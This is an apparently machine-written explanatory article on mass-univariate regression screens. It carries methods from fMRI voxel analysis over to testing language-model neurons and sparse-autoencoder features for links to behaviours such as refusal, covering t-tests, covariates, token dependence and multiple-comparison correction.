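# Mass-univariate regression screens for finding behaviour-linked neurons and features in neural networks

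## Brain voxels, network units and the practice of testing each one separately

A mass-univariate screen is a statistical search for numbers inside a neural network that vary with the model's behaviour. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as refusing a request, runs the model on many prompts and records whether it refused each one. The researcher then tests each number the network computed along the way separately, to see whether it tends to be higher or lower when the model refuses. The method is "univariate" because each test uses only one number, and "mass" because a single model can have millions of numbers to test. With so many tests, some matches turn up by chance, and the last step corrects for this.

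The practice of testing each unit separately comes from brain imaging. Since the early 1990s, imaging researchers have fitted the same small regression to every voxel, one of the cubes into which a scanner divides the brain. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, have a similar problem, with many candidate parts and little idea in advance which ones matter.

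### What there is to test inside a language model

Most large language models are transformers, networks that predict the next piece of a text. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. Both parts add their result to the vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token.

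A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input, while its weights stay the same from one input to the next. A screen tests units, and any single activation can serve as a unit.

An MLP neuron is one entry in the vector in the middle of an MLP. The nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, which is some reason to treat a neuron as a functional unit of the network. The case is weaker for a residual-stream coordinate, which is one entry of the running vector, because the layers read from the stream and write to it through matrices that mix all the coordinates. Still, a coordinate is easy to record, and every later layer uses it.

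Neurons are often hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network encodes more properties than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions in activation space. Researchers responded by building a different kind of unit.

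A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Its input is the activation vector $x$ of one token at one layer. An encoder turns $x$ into a much longer vector $f$, most of whose entries are zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from $f$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

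Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets negative values to zero. Each entry of $f$ is an SAE feature. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction in activation space that goes with one SAE feature, so the decoder rebuilds $x$ as a weighted sum of a few directions. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_1$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, and the right-hand (sparsity) term penalises a code with many or large entries. Shu and colleagues explain that without the sparsity term, the SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything. If $\lambda$ is too high, the code loses information. Limiting the SAE to a few entries at a time is meant to give each entry one recognisable meaning.

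He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Each SAE feature has its own learned threshold, and training penalises the number of non-zero entries rather than their total size. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the codes had about 16,000 or 65,000 entries, with a target of 80 or 160 active on a token. Across the model's 28 layers, the larger code yields about 1.8 million SAE features from the residual stream alone. The team also trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention and MLP parts.

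A neuron is part of the model, whereas an SAE feature is part of a description fitted to the model afterwards. This difference matters for every screening result about an SAE feature, because training a second SAE with a longer code gives a different list of units from the same network.

### What a voxel measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records the oxygenation of blood near neurons, called the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal, rather than their firing. Active neurons use more oxygen, but they also release substances that widen the local blood vessels. According to *Uses, misuses, new uses and fundamental limitations of magnetic resonance imaging*, the extra blood normally more than makes up for the extra consumption. Oxygenation therefore rises where neurons are active. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery* puts the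 peak about four to five seconds after the stimulus.

The 2004 article *fMRI Beyond the Clinic* compares the smallest voxel of the best scanners of its day to a grain of rice. These voxels measured about 1.5 by 1.5 by 4 millimetres, and a typical brain held roughly 150,000 of them. Kriegeskorte and Bandettini (2007) point out that each blob on a brain map averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons.

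Researchers even disagree about how to interpret the sign of a BOLD change. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, estimated oxygen consumption alongside BOLD and found that the two moved in opposite directions in about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change. That figure is disputed because the oxygen estimates vary widely between participants. But nobody disputes that a voxel reading is an indirect measure, and imaging researchers designed their statistics to account for this.

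### One voxel, one test

Suppose a volunteer in a scanner alternates between a task and rest, and we measure one voxel over ten scans. In arbitrary units, its signal is 2, 4, 3, 5 and 6 during the task and 1, 3, 2, 4 and 0 at rest. The averages are 4 and 2, and we want to know whether the difference is due to the task or to chance.

The null hypothesis is that the task has no effect on this voxel and the gap is due to chance. To test it, the analyst computes the t-statistic, which is the gap divided by its standard error, the typical size of the gaps that chance alone would produce. Both groups have a variance of 2.5, so the standard error is $\sqrt{2.5/5 + 2.5/5} = 1$ and the t-statistic is 2/1 = 2.

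The p-value is the probability of getting a t-statistic at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the null hypothesis were true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people often read it that way. For t = 2 and ten scans, p is about 0.08, so the voxel narrowly misses the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. With twenty scans in each condition and the same averages and variance, the standard error would halve, t would be 4, and p would fall to about 0.0003. The evidence would be stronger even though the task affected the voxel no more than before.

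This simple calculation treats the scans as independent. Real scans are taken seconds apart, so they are correlated, and imaging software accounts for this.

### From a scan to a map of test statistics

Karl Friston began developing SPM (statistical parametric mapping) software around 1991 at the Hammersmith Hospital in London. The scanners there used positron emission tomography (PET), an older method that follows a radioactive tracer through the blood. In *SPM*, a history of the software, Ashburner (2012), one of its developers, writes that until then researchers usually outlined a handful of brain structures by hand, or placed circles over them, and compared the average signal inside. He calls this wasteful because it reduced hundreds of thousands of measurements to a few. It also limited findings to the regions researchers had chosen to examine.

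The alternative was to run the test at every voxel and show the results as a map of the brain. An early version of SPM produced the first map of t-statistics, in a study that located colour processing in the brain. Each type of analysis then had its own program. Friston, Holmes and colleagues (1994), in *Statistical parametric maps in functional imaging*, combined them, because t-tests, correlations and analyses of covariance are all special cases of one equation, the general linear model. The rewrite cut the code from 33,500 lines to 5,700. From the 1994 version on, the user described the experiment once, in a table with a row for each scan, and the program fitted the same regression at each voxel.

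Flandin and Friston (2008), in *Statistical parametric mapping (SPM)*, credit the method's success largely to "the simplicity of the idea". A more concrete reason to work voxel by voxel is that there are far more voxels than scans. In a session of 100 scans with 150,000 voxels each, a single model that predicts the task from all the voxels together has to estimate 150,000 coefficients from 100 data points. Infinitely many settings of those coefficients fit the data perfectly, so the data cannot determine which is right. A model in which the task predicts all the voxels jointly has to estimate how every pair of voxels varies together, which takes more than eleven billion numbers. A regression on one voxel estimates only a few coefficients from the same 100 scans.

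Analysts can make a joint model workable by adding a rule that favours some parameter settings over others, as later methods do. But the rule then affects which voxels are credited with an effect. This was a drawback for people who wanted to know where in the brain something happened, because they wanted a separate result for each location.

Zeidman, Ashburner and colleagues (2025) recall in *SPM*, a review by the software's developers for its thirtieth anniversary, that fitting one design to many voxels at once also made the analysis feasible on modest computers. They now see a drawback in that early choice, because many useful extensions do not fit a linear model. One of their current priorities is better multivariate methods, which analyse many voxels together. They also describe the approach as a standard model that has hardly changed since it appeared.

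Liu, Zhang and Nie (2025), in *Talking to the brain*, applied the whole procedure to existing fMRI recordings of eleven people who had looked at natural images or films. They labelled the pictures by asking BLIP, a model that takes both images and text, yes-or-no questions such as whether an image contained an easily recognisable face. They discarded surplus pictures until "yes" and "no" were equally common, fitted a regression to each voxel of each person's cortex with the answers as the predictor, combined the results across people, and corrected for the number of tests. The face label picked out the fusiform face area and the building label the parahippocampal area, so machine-assigned labels were enough to recover regions that earlier work had tied to faces and to scenes.

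### What carries over to networks

Swap the pictures for prompts and the voxels for units, and the same steps describe a screen of a language model.

| Brain imaging | Language model |
|---|---|
| Voxel | Unit: an MLP neuron, a residual-stream coordinate or an SAE feature |
| Scan | Prompt |
| Task condition, such as task or rest | Behaviour label, such as refused or complied |
| Map of t-statistics | List of units ranked by t-statistic |
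| Participant | Model |

The arithmetic in the worked example would be the same if the ten readings were one neuron's activations on five prompts that the model refused and five that it answered.

A prompt of 200 tokens gives each unit 200 activations, and the researcher must reduce them to a single number for the screen, a choice that imagers do not face in the same form. The researcher can use the activation at the last token, the average or the maximum, or can keep only certain tokens. When He and colleagues looked for SAE features linked to refusal, they kept only the tokens of the model's reply and noted how often and how strongly each feature was active there. Their search started from an example of a harmful request with its refusal. A screen would also include replies that are not refusals, because otherwise a feature that is active in every reply would look like a refusal feature.

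### What does not carry over

In the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah listed the advantages of studying artificial networks rather than brains, several of which directly affect the statistics.

Network activations have no recording noise. The same network gives essentially the same activations each time it runs the same prompt, and the researcher can take more readings from exactly the same units. In a brain scan, some of the variation around the average is noise from the machine and from the volunteer's blood flow and head movement. In a network, the variation within a group of prompts comes from differences between the prompts, such as length, topic and wording. (The behaviour label can still vary between runs, because models usually pick their output tokens partly at random.) The p-value therefore concerns only what other prompts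 of the same sort would show, which is a narrower meaning than it has in brain imaging, and a result from an unusual set of prompts applies only to prompts like those.

Network activations are also quick to collect. In one of the datasets that Liu and colleagues used, each volunteer spent 30 to 40 scanning sessions looking at roughly 10,000 images. A researcher can collect activations for that many prompts in an afternoon. This weakens brain imagers' main argument for testing one voxel at a time, because with a million labelled prompts and 65,000 SAE features, a joint model has more data points than coefficients. Researchers still have reason to test units separately when they want a readable result for each one, or when the behaviour is so rare that labelled examples run short. Having many prompts also has a drawback, because even a trivial difference then produces a tiny p-value.

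Researchers can set a neuron in a network to zero, or to any other value, and observe how the output changes. Neuroscientists can do something comparable in animals with optogenetics, which uses light to switch neurons on or off, but Olah considers this trivial in artificial networks by comparison. Someone who finds a significant unit in a network can therefore follow up by changing it and measuring the effect, while an imager who finds a significant voxel in a healthy volunteer often can't do the equivalent.

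Network units lack the spatial structure of voxels. Neighbouring voxels behave alike because they share tissue and blood supply, and because researchers deliberately blur the scans. Flandin and Friston explain that SPM uses this similarity by treating the map as a smooth surface and counting peaks rather than voxels, which permits a more lenient threshold than correcting for every voxel separately. In a network, a neuron's index within its layer is arbitrary, since shuffling an MLP's neurons along with their weights leaves its outputs unchanged. Units do vary together, often strongly, but not because their indices are adjacent, so a lone significant neuron gains no support from its neighbours on the list.

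Different networks also have no common space in which to match their units. Brain imaging researchers warp each brain to fit a common template, so they can test whether an effect holds across people. According to Ashburner, a very significant result in one volunteer is still a study with a sample of one, and SPM added a two-stage analysis in 1999 to address this. Copies of one network match unit for unit, so other researchers can check a finding on the same neuron. But if two networks started training from different random weights, neuron 4,000 in one does not correspond to neuron 4,000 in the other. Screening one model with more prompts therefore doesn't show whether a finding holds in other models.

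### The assumption that each unit can stand alone

In both brains and networks, the method assumes that a unit's relation to the behaviour will show in its own activations, regardless of what the other units are doing. Users of the method in other fields know this limitation. *Beyond the one-way ANOVA for ’omics data*, on large biological datasets, notes that testing each variable separately does not account for how the variables vary together. *LIMO EEG*, which describes a toolbox for scalp electrode recordings, warns that separate tests can miss subtler effects that develop over time or space, but adds that the multivariate methods that would catch them are much harder to interpret.

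The assumption seems risky in a transformer, because the layers compute with weighted sums over whole vectors and seldom depend on one entry by itself. It could still hold well enough to be useful, and better for some units than for others. It should hold best for SAE features, since the sparsity penalty is meant to make single entries meaningful.

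## The regression fitted to each unit

The two-group comparison in the worked example is a small case of the general linear model, which brain imagers fit to every voxel and which needs no changes for a neural network. Suppose a researcher runs $n$ prompts and records one activation per unit on each. For unit $j$ the model is

$$y_j = X\beta_j + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $y_j$ is the column of $n$ activations. $X$ is the design matrix, with a row for each prompt and a column for each variable that might explain the activations, such as whether the model refused. The vector $\beta_j$ holds one coefficient per column, and $\varepsilon_j$ holds the errors, the part of each activation that the columns do not explain. Jenkinson, Bijsterbosch and colleagues explain in *Short Introduction to the General Linear Model for Neuroimaging* that the data change from one voxel to the next while the columns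 of $X$ usually stay the same.

Least squares picks the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. The review *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* gives the solution for a single voxel, and it holds for any unit:

$$\hat\beta_j = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y_j$$

The factor multiplying $y_j$ is the same for every unit, so it only needs to be computed once. Estimating the coefficients for 65,000 SAE features on 10,000 prompts then takes one matrix multiplication, which runs in a few seconds.

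### Contrasts and the t-statistic

The ten readings from the worked example can serve as one neuron's activations: 2, 4, 3, 5 and 6 on prompts the model refused, and 1, 3, 2, 4 and 0 on prompts it answered. The design matrix has a column of ones and a column with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. Least squares gives both coefficients the value 2. The first coefficient is the neuron's average activation on answered prompts, and the second is how much higher its average is on refused prompts.

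A contrast is a list of weights $c$, one per coefficient, that turns a question into a number to test. Here $c = (0, 1)$ singles out the refusal coefficient. The t-statistic divides the weighted sum by its standard error:

$$t_j = \frac{c^\top\hat\beta_j}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_j^2\;c^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}c}}$$

The term $\hat\sigma_j^2$ is the sum of squared errors divided by the degrees of freedom (the number of prompts minus the number of columns). In the example, the squared errors add up to 20 with 8 degrees of freedom, so $\hat\sigma_j^2 = 2.5$. The other factor is $1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4$. The standard error is therefore $\sqrt{2.5 \times 0.4} = 1$ and t is 2, as before.

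Contrasts become more useful with more conditions. Suppose the prompts are harmful or harmless, and in English or French, and $X$ has a column for each combination, in the order harmful English, harmless English, harmful French, harmless French. The weights (1, −1, 1, −1) test whether the unit responds to harm across both languages, and (1, −1, −1, 1) test whether that response differs between the languages. Ashburner counts such factorial designs, which cross two or more conditions, among the most important advances in the 1994 version of SPM.

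Neuroimaging researchers usually run one-sided tests, which detect only increases. In a language model, a unit whose activation falls before a refusal is as interesting as one whose activation rises, so a two-sided test makes more sense.

### Two groups with unequal spread

The calculation above assumes that the activations vary equally in both groups, and it pools the groups to estimate a single variance. Welch's t-test drops that assumption. With group averages $\bar y_1$ and $\bar y_0$, variances $s_1^2$ and $s_0^2$, and sizes $n_1$ and $n_0$,

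$$t = \frac{\bar y_1 - \bar y_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_0^2/n_0}}$$

This is still a regression on a column of zeros and ones. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that the coefficient equals the difference in means, and that HC2, a standard correction for unequal variances, reproduces Welch's standard error exactly. It also shows that without the correction, the ordinary formula for the coefficient's variance comes close to $s_1^2/n_0 + s_0^2/n_1$ in large samples, which divides each group's variance by the size of the other group.

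Using Welch's t-test instead of the ordinary one matters when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model refuses 50 prompts out of 1,000, and a unit's activation has variance 4 on the refused prompts and 1 on the rest. For a difference in means of 0.4, the ordinary t is about 2.6 and Welch's is 1.4. Welch's test also uses about 50 degrees of freedom instead of 998, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the small group.

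In a screen, the ratio of the two groups' variances differs from unit to unit, so the same ordinary t can be strong evidence for one unit and weak evidence for another. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, measured this by simulating voxels of pure noise. When the groups differed in size and strongly in variance, the distribution of the ordinary statistic varied across voxels, while that of a generalised Welch statistic stayed the same. The ordinary and Welch statistics are equal when two groups are the same size, so a researcher can avoid most of the problem by collecting as many refusals as answers.

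*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applies Welch's test to language models. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, took absolute values, computed Welch's t for each unit and kept the top 1%. Because of the absolute values, a unit that averages 3 on grammatical sentences and −3 on ungrammatical ones would score close to zero, even though it distinguishes the two.

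### Effect size

The t-statistic grows with the number of prompts, so it is a poor measure of how strongly a unit responds. Cohen's d leaves the number of prompts out:

$$d = \frac{\bar y_1 - \bar y_0}{s}, \qquad t = d\,\sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_0}{n_1 + n_0}}$$

where $s$ is the pooled standard deviation within the groups. In the ten-prompt example $s$ is 1.58 and $d$ is 1.26. If both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen refused prompt then has the higher activation about 81% of the time. With 5,000 prompts in each group, a $d$ of 0.04 is enough for a t of 2, yet the refused prompt has the higher activation only 51% of the time. A unit like that is of little use for predicting refusals, however small its p-value.

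Standardised effect sizes can mislead when researchers compare versions of a model, because the denominator can change. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, measured how the 147,456 MLP neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, respond to elements of Python such as the `for` loop. The measure, which is similar to Cohen's $d$, divides each neuron's response by that neuron's standard deviation on ordinary code. These standard deviations shrank during training, so the standardised response grew for 144 of 169 Python elements, while the raw response fell for 148. Researchers who compare $d$ between checkpoints should also report the raw difference.

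### Activation on behaviour, or behaviour on activation

So far, the unit's activation has been the outcome and the behaviour the predictor. Swapping the two gives the same t-statistic in ordinary least squares with the same covariates.

The reason is a fact that Jenkinson and colleagues point out: a regression with covariates gives the same result as one in which the analyst has already removed the covariates from both sides. (The degrees of freedom still have to count them.) That leaves one outcome and one predictor, with a correlation $r$ between them, and the t-statistic for the slope is

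$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{\nu}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

where $\nu$ is the degrees of freedom. Correlation is symmetric, so swapping the two changes nothing. In the example $r$ is 0.577. The slope of activation on refusal is 2 and the slope of refusal on activation is 1/6, but both are twice their standard errors. The equality holds only for the ordinary standard error and can fail with corrections such as HC2.

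In *Massively univariate analysis of a motor task from the Localizer dataset*, a tutorial for the imaging software Nilearn, Fritsch (2014) runs the regression in both directions on the same data. The tutorial looks for voxels whose response to a button-press task correlated, across 89 people, with how fast each person read made-up words. One function treats the voxels as predictors of reading speed, and the other treats reading speed as the predictor of each voxel. The first finds 3 significant voxels and the second finds 11, because they correct differently for the number of tests.

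When the researcher sets the condition, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, the condition is a natural predictor. A refusal comes after the activation, so using the refusal as the outcome follows the order of events. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) also uses behaviour as the outcome, regressing each type of language error in stroke patients on the amount of damage in each brain region. The t-statistic is the same in either direction, so the choice adds no evidence about cause. If a regression instead predicts the behaviour from several units at once, each coefficient measures a unit's association with the behaviour when the other units are held constant.

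Many behaviour labels have only two values, and for these analysts often prefer logistic regression. It models the probability $p_i$ that the model refuses prompt $i$:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = a + b\,y_{ij}$$

Logistic regression keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1, which a straight line does not. The coefficient $b$ is the change in the log-odds of refusal per unit of activation. In the ten-prompt example $b$ is 0.94, so each extra unit of activation multiplies the odds of refusal by about 2.6. Dividing $b$ by its standard error gives a z-statistic of 1.54 and a p-value of 0.12, whereas least squares gives a t-statistic of 2 and a p-value of 0.08. With many prompts and a weak effect, the two tests give nearly the same result.

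Linear and logistic regression give different results for the strongest units. If every refused prompt has a higher activation than every answered one, the logistic fit keeps improving as $b$ grows, so no finite value is best. Software stops at some large $b$ with an even larger standard error, so the unit that separates the prompts perfectly gets a p-value close to 1. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares the fit with and without the unit, avoids this. Logistic regression also needs a separate iterative fit for each unit, but it lets a researcher oversample refusals when they are rare, because doing so shifts $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged if the model is right.

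### Which tokens to read

How the researcher reduces a unit's activations across a prompt to one number can determine whether a screen finds that unit. Suppose an SAE feature has an activation of 10 on one token of a 50-token prompt and 0 on the others. Its average is 0.2, its maximum is 10, and its value at the last token is probably 0. A screen that uses the average will tend to miss this feature, and one that uses the last token will miss it almost entirely. A screen that uses the maximum would find it, but the maximum also tends to rise with prompt length, because a longer prompt has more chances of a high value.

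The last token of the prompt is a common place to read a unit's activation because the model has by then processed the whole prompt and is about to respond. In a chat model, though, it is often a formatting token that is the same on every prompt. If activations are read from the reply instead, a unit that responds to the word "sorry" will separate refusals from answers very well, but it may only register a refusal already under way.

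Wilam measured each neuron's response at the first token of the Python element in question and found that the results depended heavily on how the token was used and whether it was indented. The word `for` begins a loop and also appears in list comprehensions, which are a compact way to build lists. For each use, Wilam took the 5% of neurons with the largest response. The two sets overlapped by about a quarter, compared with 5% expected by chance and 87% when the measurement was repeated with new surrounding code. For loops alone, the sets for indented and unindented `for` overlapped by only about half, because the model has one token for `for` at the start of a line and another for `for` after a space.

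A neuron's usual activation also depends on where in the text it is measured. Wilam therefore calculated each neuron's average and spread separately for four classes of token and five stretches of the prompt. Coarser groupings changed which neurons were in the top 5%, and the median overlap with the original sets was 73% to 87%. A screen of refusals would therefore need to measure every prompt at a comparable position or include each measurement's position in the regression.

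### Covariates

A covariate is a column of $X$ that the researcher includes to account for something other than the behaviour. Suppose a unit's activation rises by 0.01 with every extra token in the prompt, and refused prompts are on average 40 tokens longer. The unit will be 0.4 higher on refused prompts even if it has nothing to do with refusal. With prompt length as a column, the model becomes

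$$y_j = x\beta_j + Z\gamma_j + \varepsilon_j$$

where $x$ is the behaviour label and $Z$ holds the covariates, including the column of ones. The length column absorbs the 0.4, and $\beta_j$ falls to about zero.

A covariate unrelated to the behaviour can help as well. If topic explains much of a unit's variation, including it reduces the residual error and makes a real effect easier to detect. Each covariate uses one degree of freedom, which matters in an imaging study with 30 volunteers but hardly matters with 10,000 prompts.

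Covariates that correlate strongly with the behaviour are harder to handle. Jenkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a volunteer whose head moves in time with the stimulus. The regression tests only the part of the signal that head movement cannot explain, and the estimate becomes less certain as that part shrinks. The standard error grows by about 12% if a covariate has a correlation of 0.45 with the behaviour, and more than doubles at 0.89. If the model refuses every prompt about weapons and no others, the correlation is perfect and no regression can distinguish a weapons unit from a refusal unit. The only remedy is to collect other prompts, such as harmless questions about weapons that the model answers.

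Jenkinson and colleagues recommend balancing the groups as far as possible and adjusting for any remaining imbalance. Wilam's design shows why both steps are useful. To remove the effect of the word itself, Wilam subtracted each neuron's response to prompts in which `for` appears in a comment, a string or a name. The surrounding code was also supposed to match, but for eight kinds of statement it did not. The share of prompts with a particular neighbouring construct differed by as much as 68 percentage points, against a planned limit of 15. Correcting the mismatch for `for` loops changed the overall pattern of responses about three times as much as drawing new surrounding code did.

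In the same model, lengthening the prompts affected 2.4% of the neurons for a typical Python element but 49% for the `for` loop. Part of this effect arose because a longer prompt moved the reading into a different fifth of the text, which changed the baseline for comparison.

Shared vocabulary is the most likely confound in language models, and SAE features in GPT-2 small are one example. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for it in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers had found that tasks from the same cognitive domain tended to use the same neurons, but such tasks also tend to use the same words. They therefore measured how similar the tasks' vocabularies were and ran a regression over all 1,035 pairs of tasks to test whether sharing neurons was still associated with sharing a domain after controlling for vocabulary.

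Variables that are consequences of the behaviour do not belong among the covariates. For example, reply length will correlate strongly with refusal because refusals are usually short. Adjusting for length would remove part of the difference the researcher wants to find.

### Units that are mostly zero

An SAE feature is active on very few tokens, on average about one in 800 in the sparsest SAEs that He and colleagues trained. Most of a feature's values are still zero after averaging over a 50-token prompt. MLP neurons and residual-stream coordinates seldom have this problem, although their activations can be heavily skewed.

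The t-test works poorly on such data. Suppose an SAE feature is active on 12 of 500 refused prompts and 2 of 500 answered ones, always with a value of 1. Welch's t is then 2.7. If one of the 12 values were 40 instead, the difference in means would grow almost fivefold, but the standard error would grow even more. t would drop to 1.2, so a single strong activation on a refused prompt would make the evidence for a link with refusal look weaker.

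One alternative is to record only whether the SAE feature was active on each prompt, and to compare 12 in 500 with 2 in 500. Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.01 in both versions of the example. Logistic regression on the same yes-or-no values can include covariates. Analysts who also care how strongly the feature fired can add a separate regression on the active prompts alone, though 14 prompts would be little data for it.

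Another option is a rank test such as the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the activations together and compares the ranks of the two groups. If the highest activation is 40, its size has no effect beyond its rank. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) uses this test to compare groups of tokens within neurons of GPT-2 XL. When most activations are zero, however, nearly all the prompts tie for the lowest rank, and the test gives almost the same result as counting the active prompts in each group.

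None of these tests can find a significant effect for a very rare SAE feature. If refusals and answers are equally common and a feature is active on only five prompts, all of which the model refused, the p-value is still about 0.06. Researchers can drop such features before testing, as long as the rule for dropping them does not use the behaviour label. This also leaves fewer tests to correct for.

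### Why tokens are not independent observations

Tokens from the same prompt tend to have similar activations, because they share a topic and a style and because attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Giving every token its own row in $X$, instead of pooling, would turn 200 prompts of 50 tokens each into 10,000 rows, but the fiftieth token of a prompt would add much less information than a new prompt would.

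The within-prompt correlation $\rho$ measures this resemblance. It is the share of a unit's variance that comes from differences between prompts. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of single tokens, the average of $m$ tokens from one prompt has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Independent tokens would give $\sigma^2/m$. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys and which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, applies to language models. For 50 tokens and a correlation of 0.3 it is

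$$1 + 49 \times 0.3 = 15.7$$

The 10,000 tokens therefore carry as much information as 10,000/15.7, or about 640, independent ones. The true standard error is $\sqrt{15.7} \approx 4$ times the one standard software computes. With this correction, a t-statistic of 5.1, which has a p-value below one in a million, falls to about 1.3, which has a p-value of about 0.2.

Longer prompts would barely help, because at this correlation a prompt of any length counts for at most $1/0.3$, or about 3.3, independent observations, so the 200 prompts count for at most 667. Doubling the number of prompts doubles the information. The formula applies when all the tokens in a prompt have the same label, as with refusal. If the label changes from token to token, as with whether a word is a noun, the researcher can compare tokens within a prompt and the correlation does less harm.

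Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, shows how large the error can be in practice. Korun gave GPT-2 three types of prompt meant to cause different kinds of hallucination, with 15 prompts per type and 60 generated tokens per prompt, and repeated the generation 20 times. Each measurement summarised a whole activation vector, for example by its length or its closeness to clusters of word vectors. Tests on single tokens exaggerated significance by a factor of 4 to 16. They found highly significant differences in the last layer's closeness to clusters in most of the 20 runs, while tests on whole prompts found a difference across the three types in at most one run.

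Biologists face the same problem when they measure many single cells from each person or animal. In *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression*, methods that treated each cell as independent reported hundreds of genes as different in data simulated with no difference between two groups. *Single-cell differential expression analysis between conditions within nested settings* explains that the Wilcoxon rank test also assumes independence, so switching to it does not help.

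Whole prompts can also depend on each other. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and every reply the model generated to any of them, and treats each group as one observation. This grouping reduced one set of 195 prompts to 75 observations. For one measurement, counting every row as independent would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

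### Allowing for the dependence

The simplest remedy is to average each unit over the tokens of each prompt and run the regression on the 200 averages. In the example, this gives the correct $t$ of about 1.3 without estimating $\rho$. It also changes Cohen's $d$, which is 0.10 using the standard deviation across single tokens and 0.18 using the standard deviation across prompt averages, so anyone reporting $d$ needs to specify which they used.

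Cluster-robust standard errors let the analyst keep a row for each token. The coefficients stay the same, but the estimate of their variance becomes

$$(X^\top X)^{-1}\Bigl(\sum_g X_g^\top \hat\varepsilon_{jg}\,\hat\varepsilon_{jg}^\top X_g\Bigr)(X^\top X)^{-1}$$

where $g$ runs over prompts, and $X_g$ and $\hat\varepsilon_{jg}$ are the rows and errors that belong to prompt $g$. The middle term multiplies the errors of tokens in the same prompt. If a prompt's errors tend to be all positive or all negative, the products add up and the standard error grows. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which recommends the method for benchmark questions that come in groups, notes that a group whose members agree perfectly ends up counting as one observation.

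This works only with enough prompts. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50 clusters, below which the standard errors tend to be too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that these standard errors can fail on small benchmarks, and favours a Bayesian model of the groups in those cases. A screen with 200 prompts is fairly safe, but 15 per condition, as in Korun's experiment, would be too few.

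A mixed model describes the dependence explicitly by adding a term $u_{ij}$ that all the tokens of prompt $i$ share:

$$y_{itj} = x_i^\top\beta_j + u_{ij} + \varepsilon_{itj}$$

Here $t$ indexes the tokens and $x_i$ is the prompt's row of the design matrix. The model estimates how much $u_{ij}$ varies between prompts and uses that estimate to weight prompts of different lengths. Biologists disagree about whether mixed models like this one are better than simple averaging. Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld (2021), in *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies*, found that averaging each person's cells missed real differences that mixed models detected. Murphy and Skene (2022), in *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods*, corrected what they considered flaws in that comparison, reran it, and found that averaging did better.

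The choice between a mixed model and averaging over each prompt's tokens matters less in a screen of network units. When every prompt has the same number of tokens and a single label, the two methods give the same t-statistic in nearly all cases, so a mixed model can improve on averaging only when prompt lengths differ widely. A mixed model also needs an iterative fit for every unit, whereas averaging keeps the single matrix multiplication that makes screening a million units practical.

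## Correcting for thousands of tests

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, ran an ordinary brain-scanning experiment on a dead salmon. They showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. Photographs appeared for 10 seconds at a time, followed by 12 seconds of rest, and the scanner recorded 140 images. The team fitted a regression to each of 8,064 voxels to test whether the signal was higher during the photographs than at rest. At an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001, 16 voxels were significant, and several of them formed a cluster inside the brain cavity.

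At that threshold about one test in a thousand is significant by chance, so 8,064 tests should give about eight false positives. The salmon had twice as many, which is not very surprising, because the team had blurred the scans and false positives in blurred scans tend to clump. With either of two standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even when the team relaxed the significance level from 0.05 to 0.25.

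Many imaging researchers were not correcting for the number of tests. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues reported that 74% of 260 articles published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 that fitted a general linear model to fMRI data made this correction. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 researchers did.

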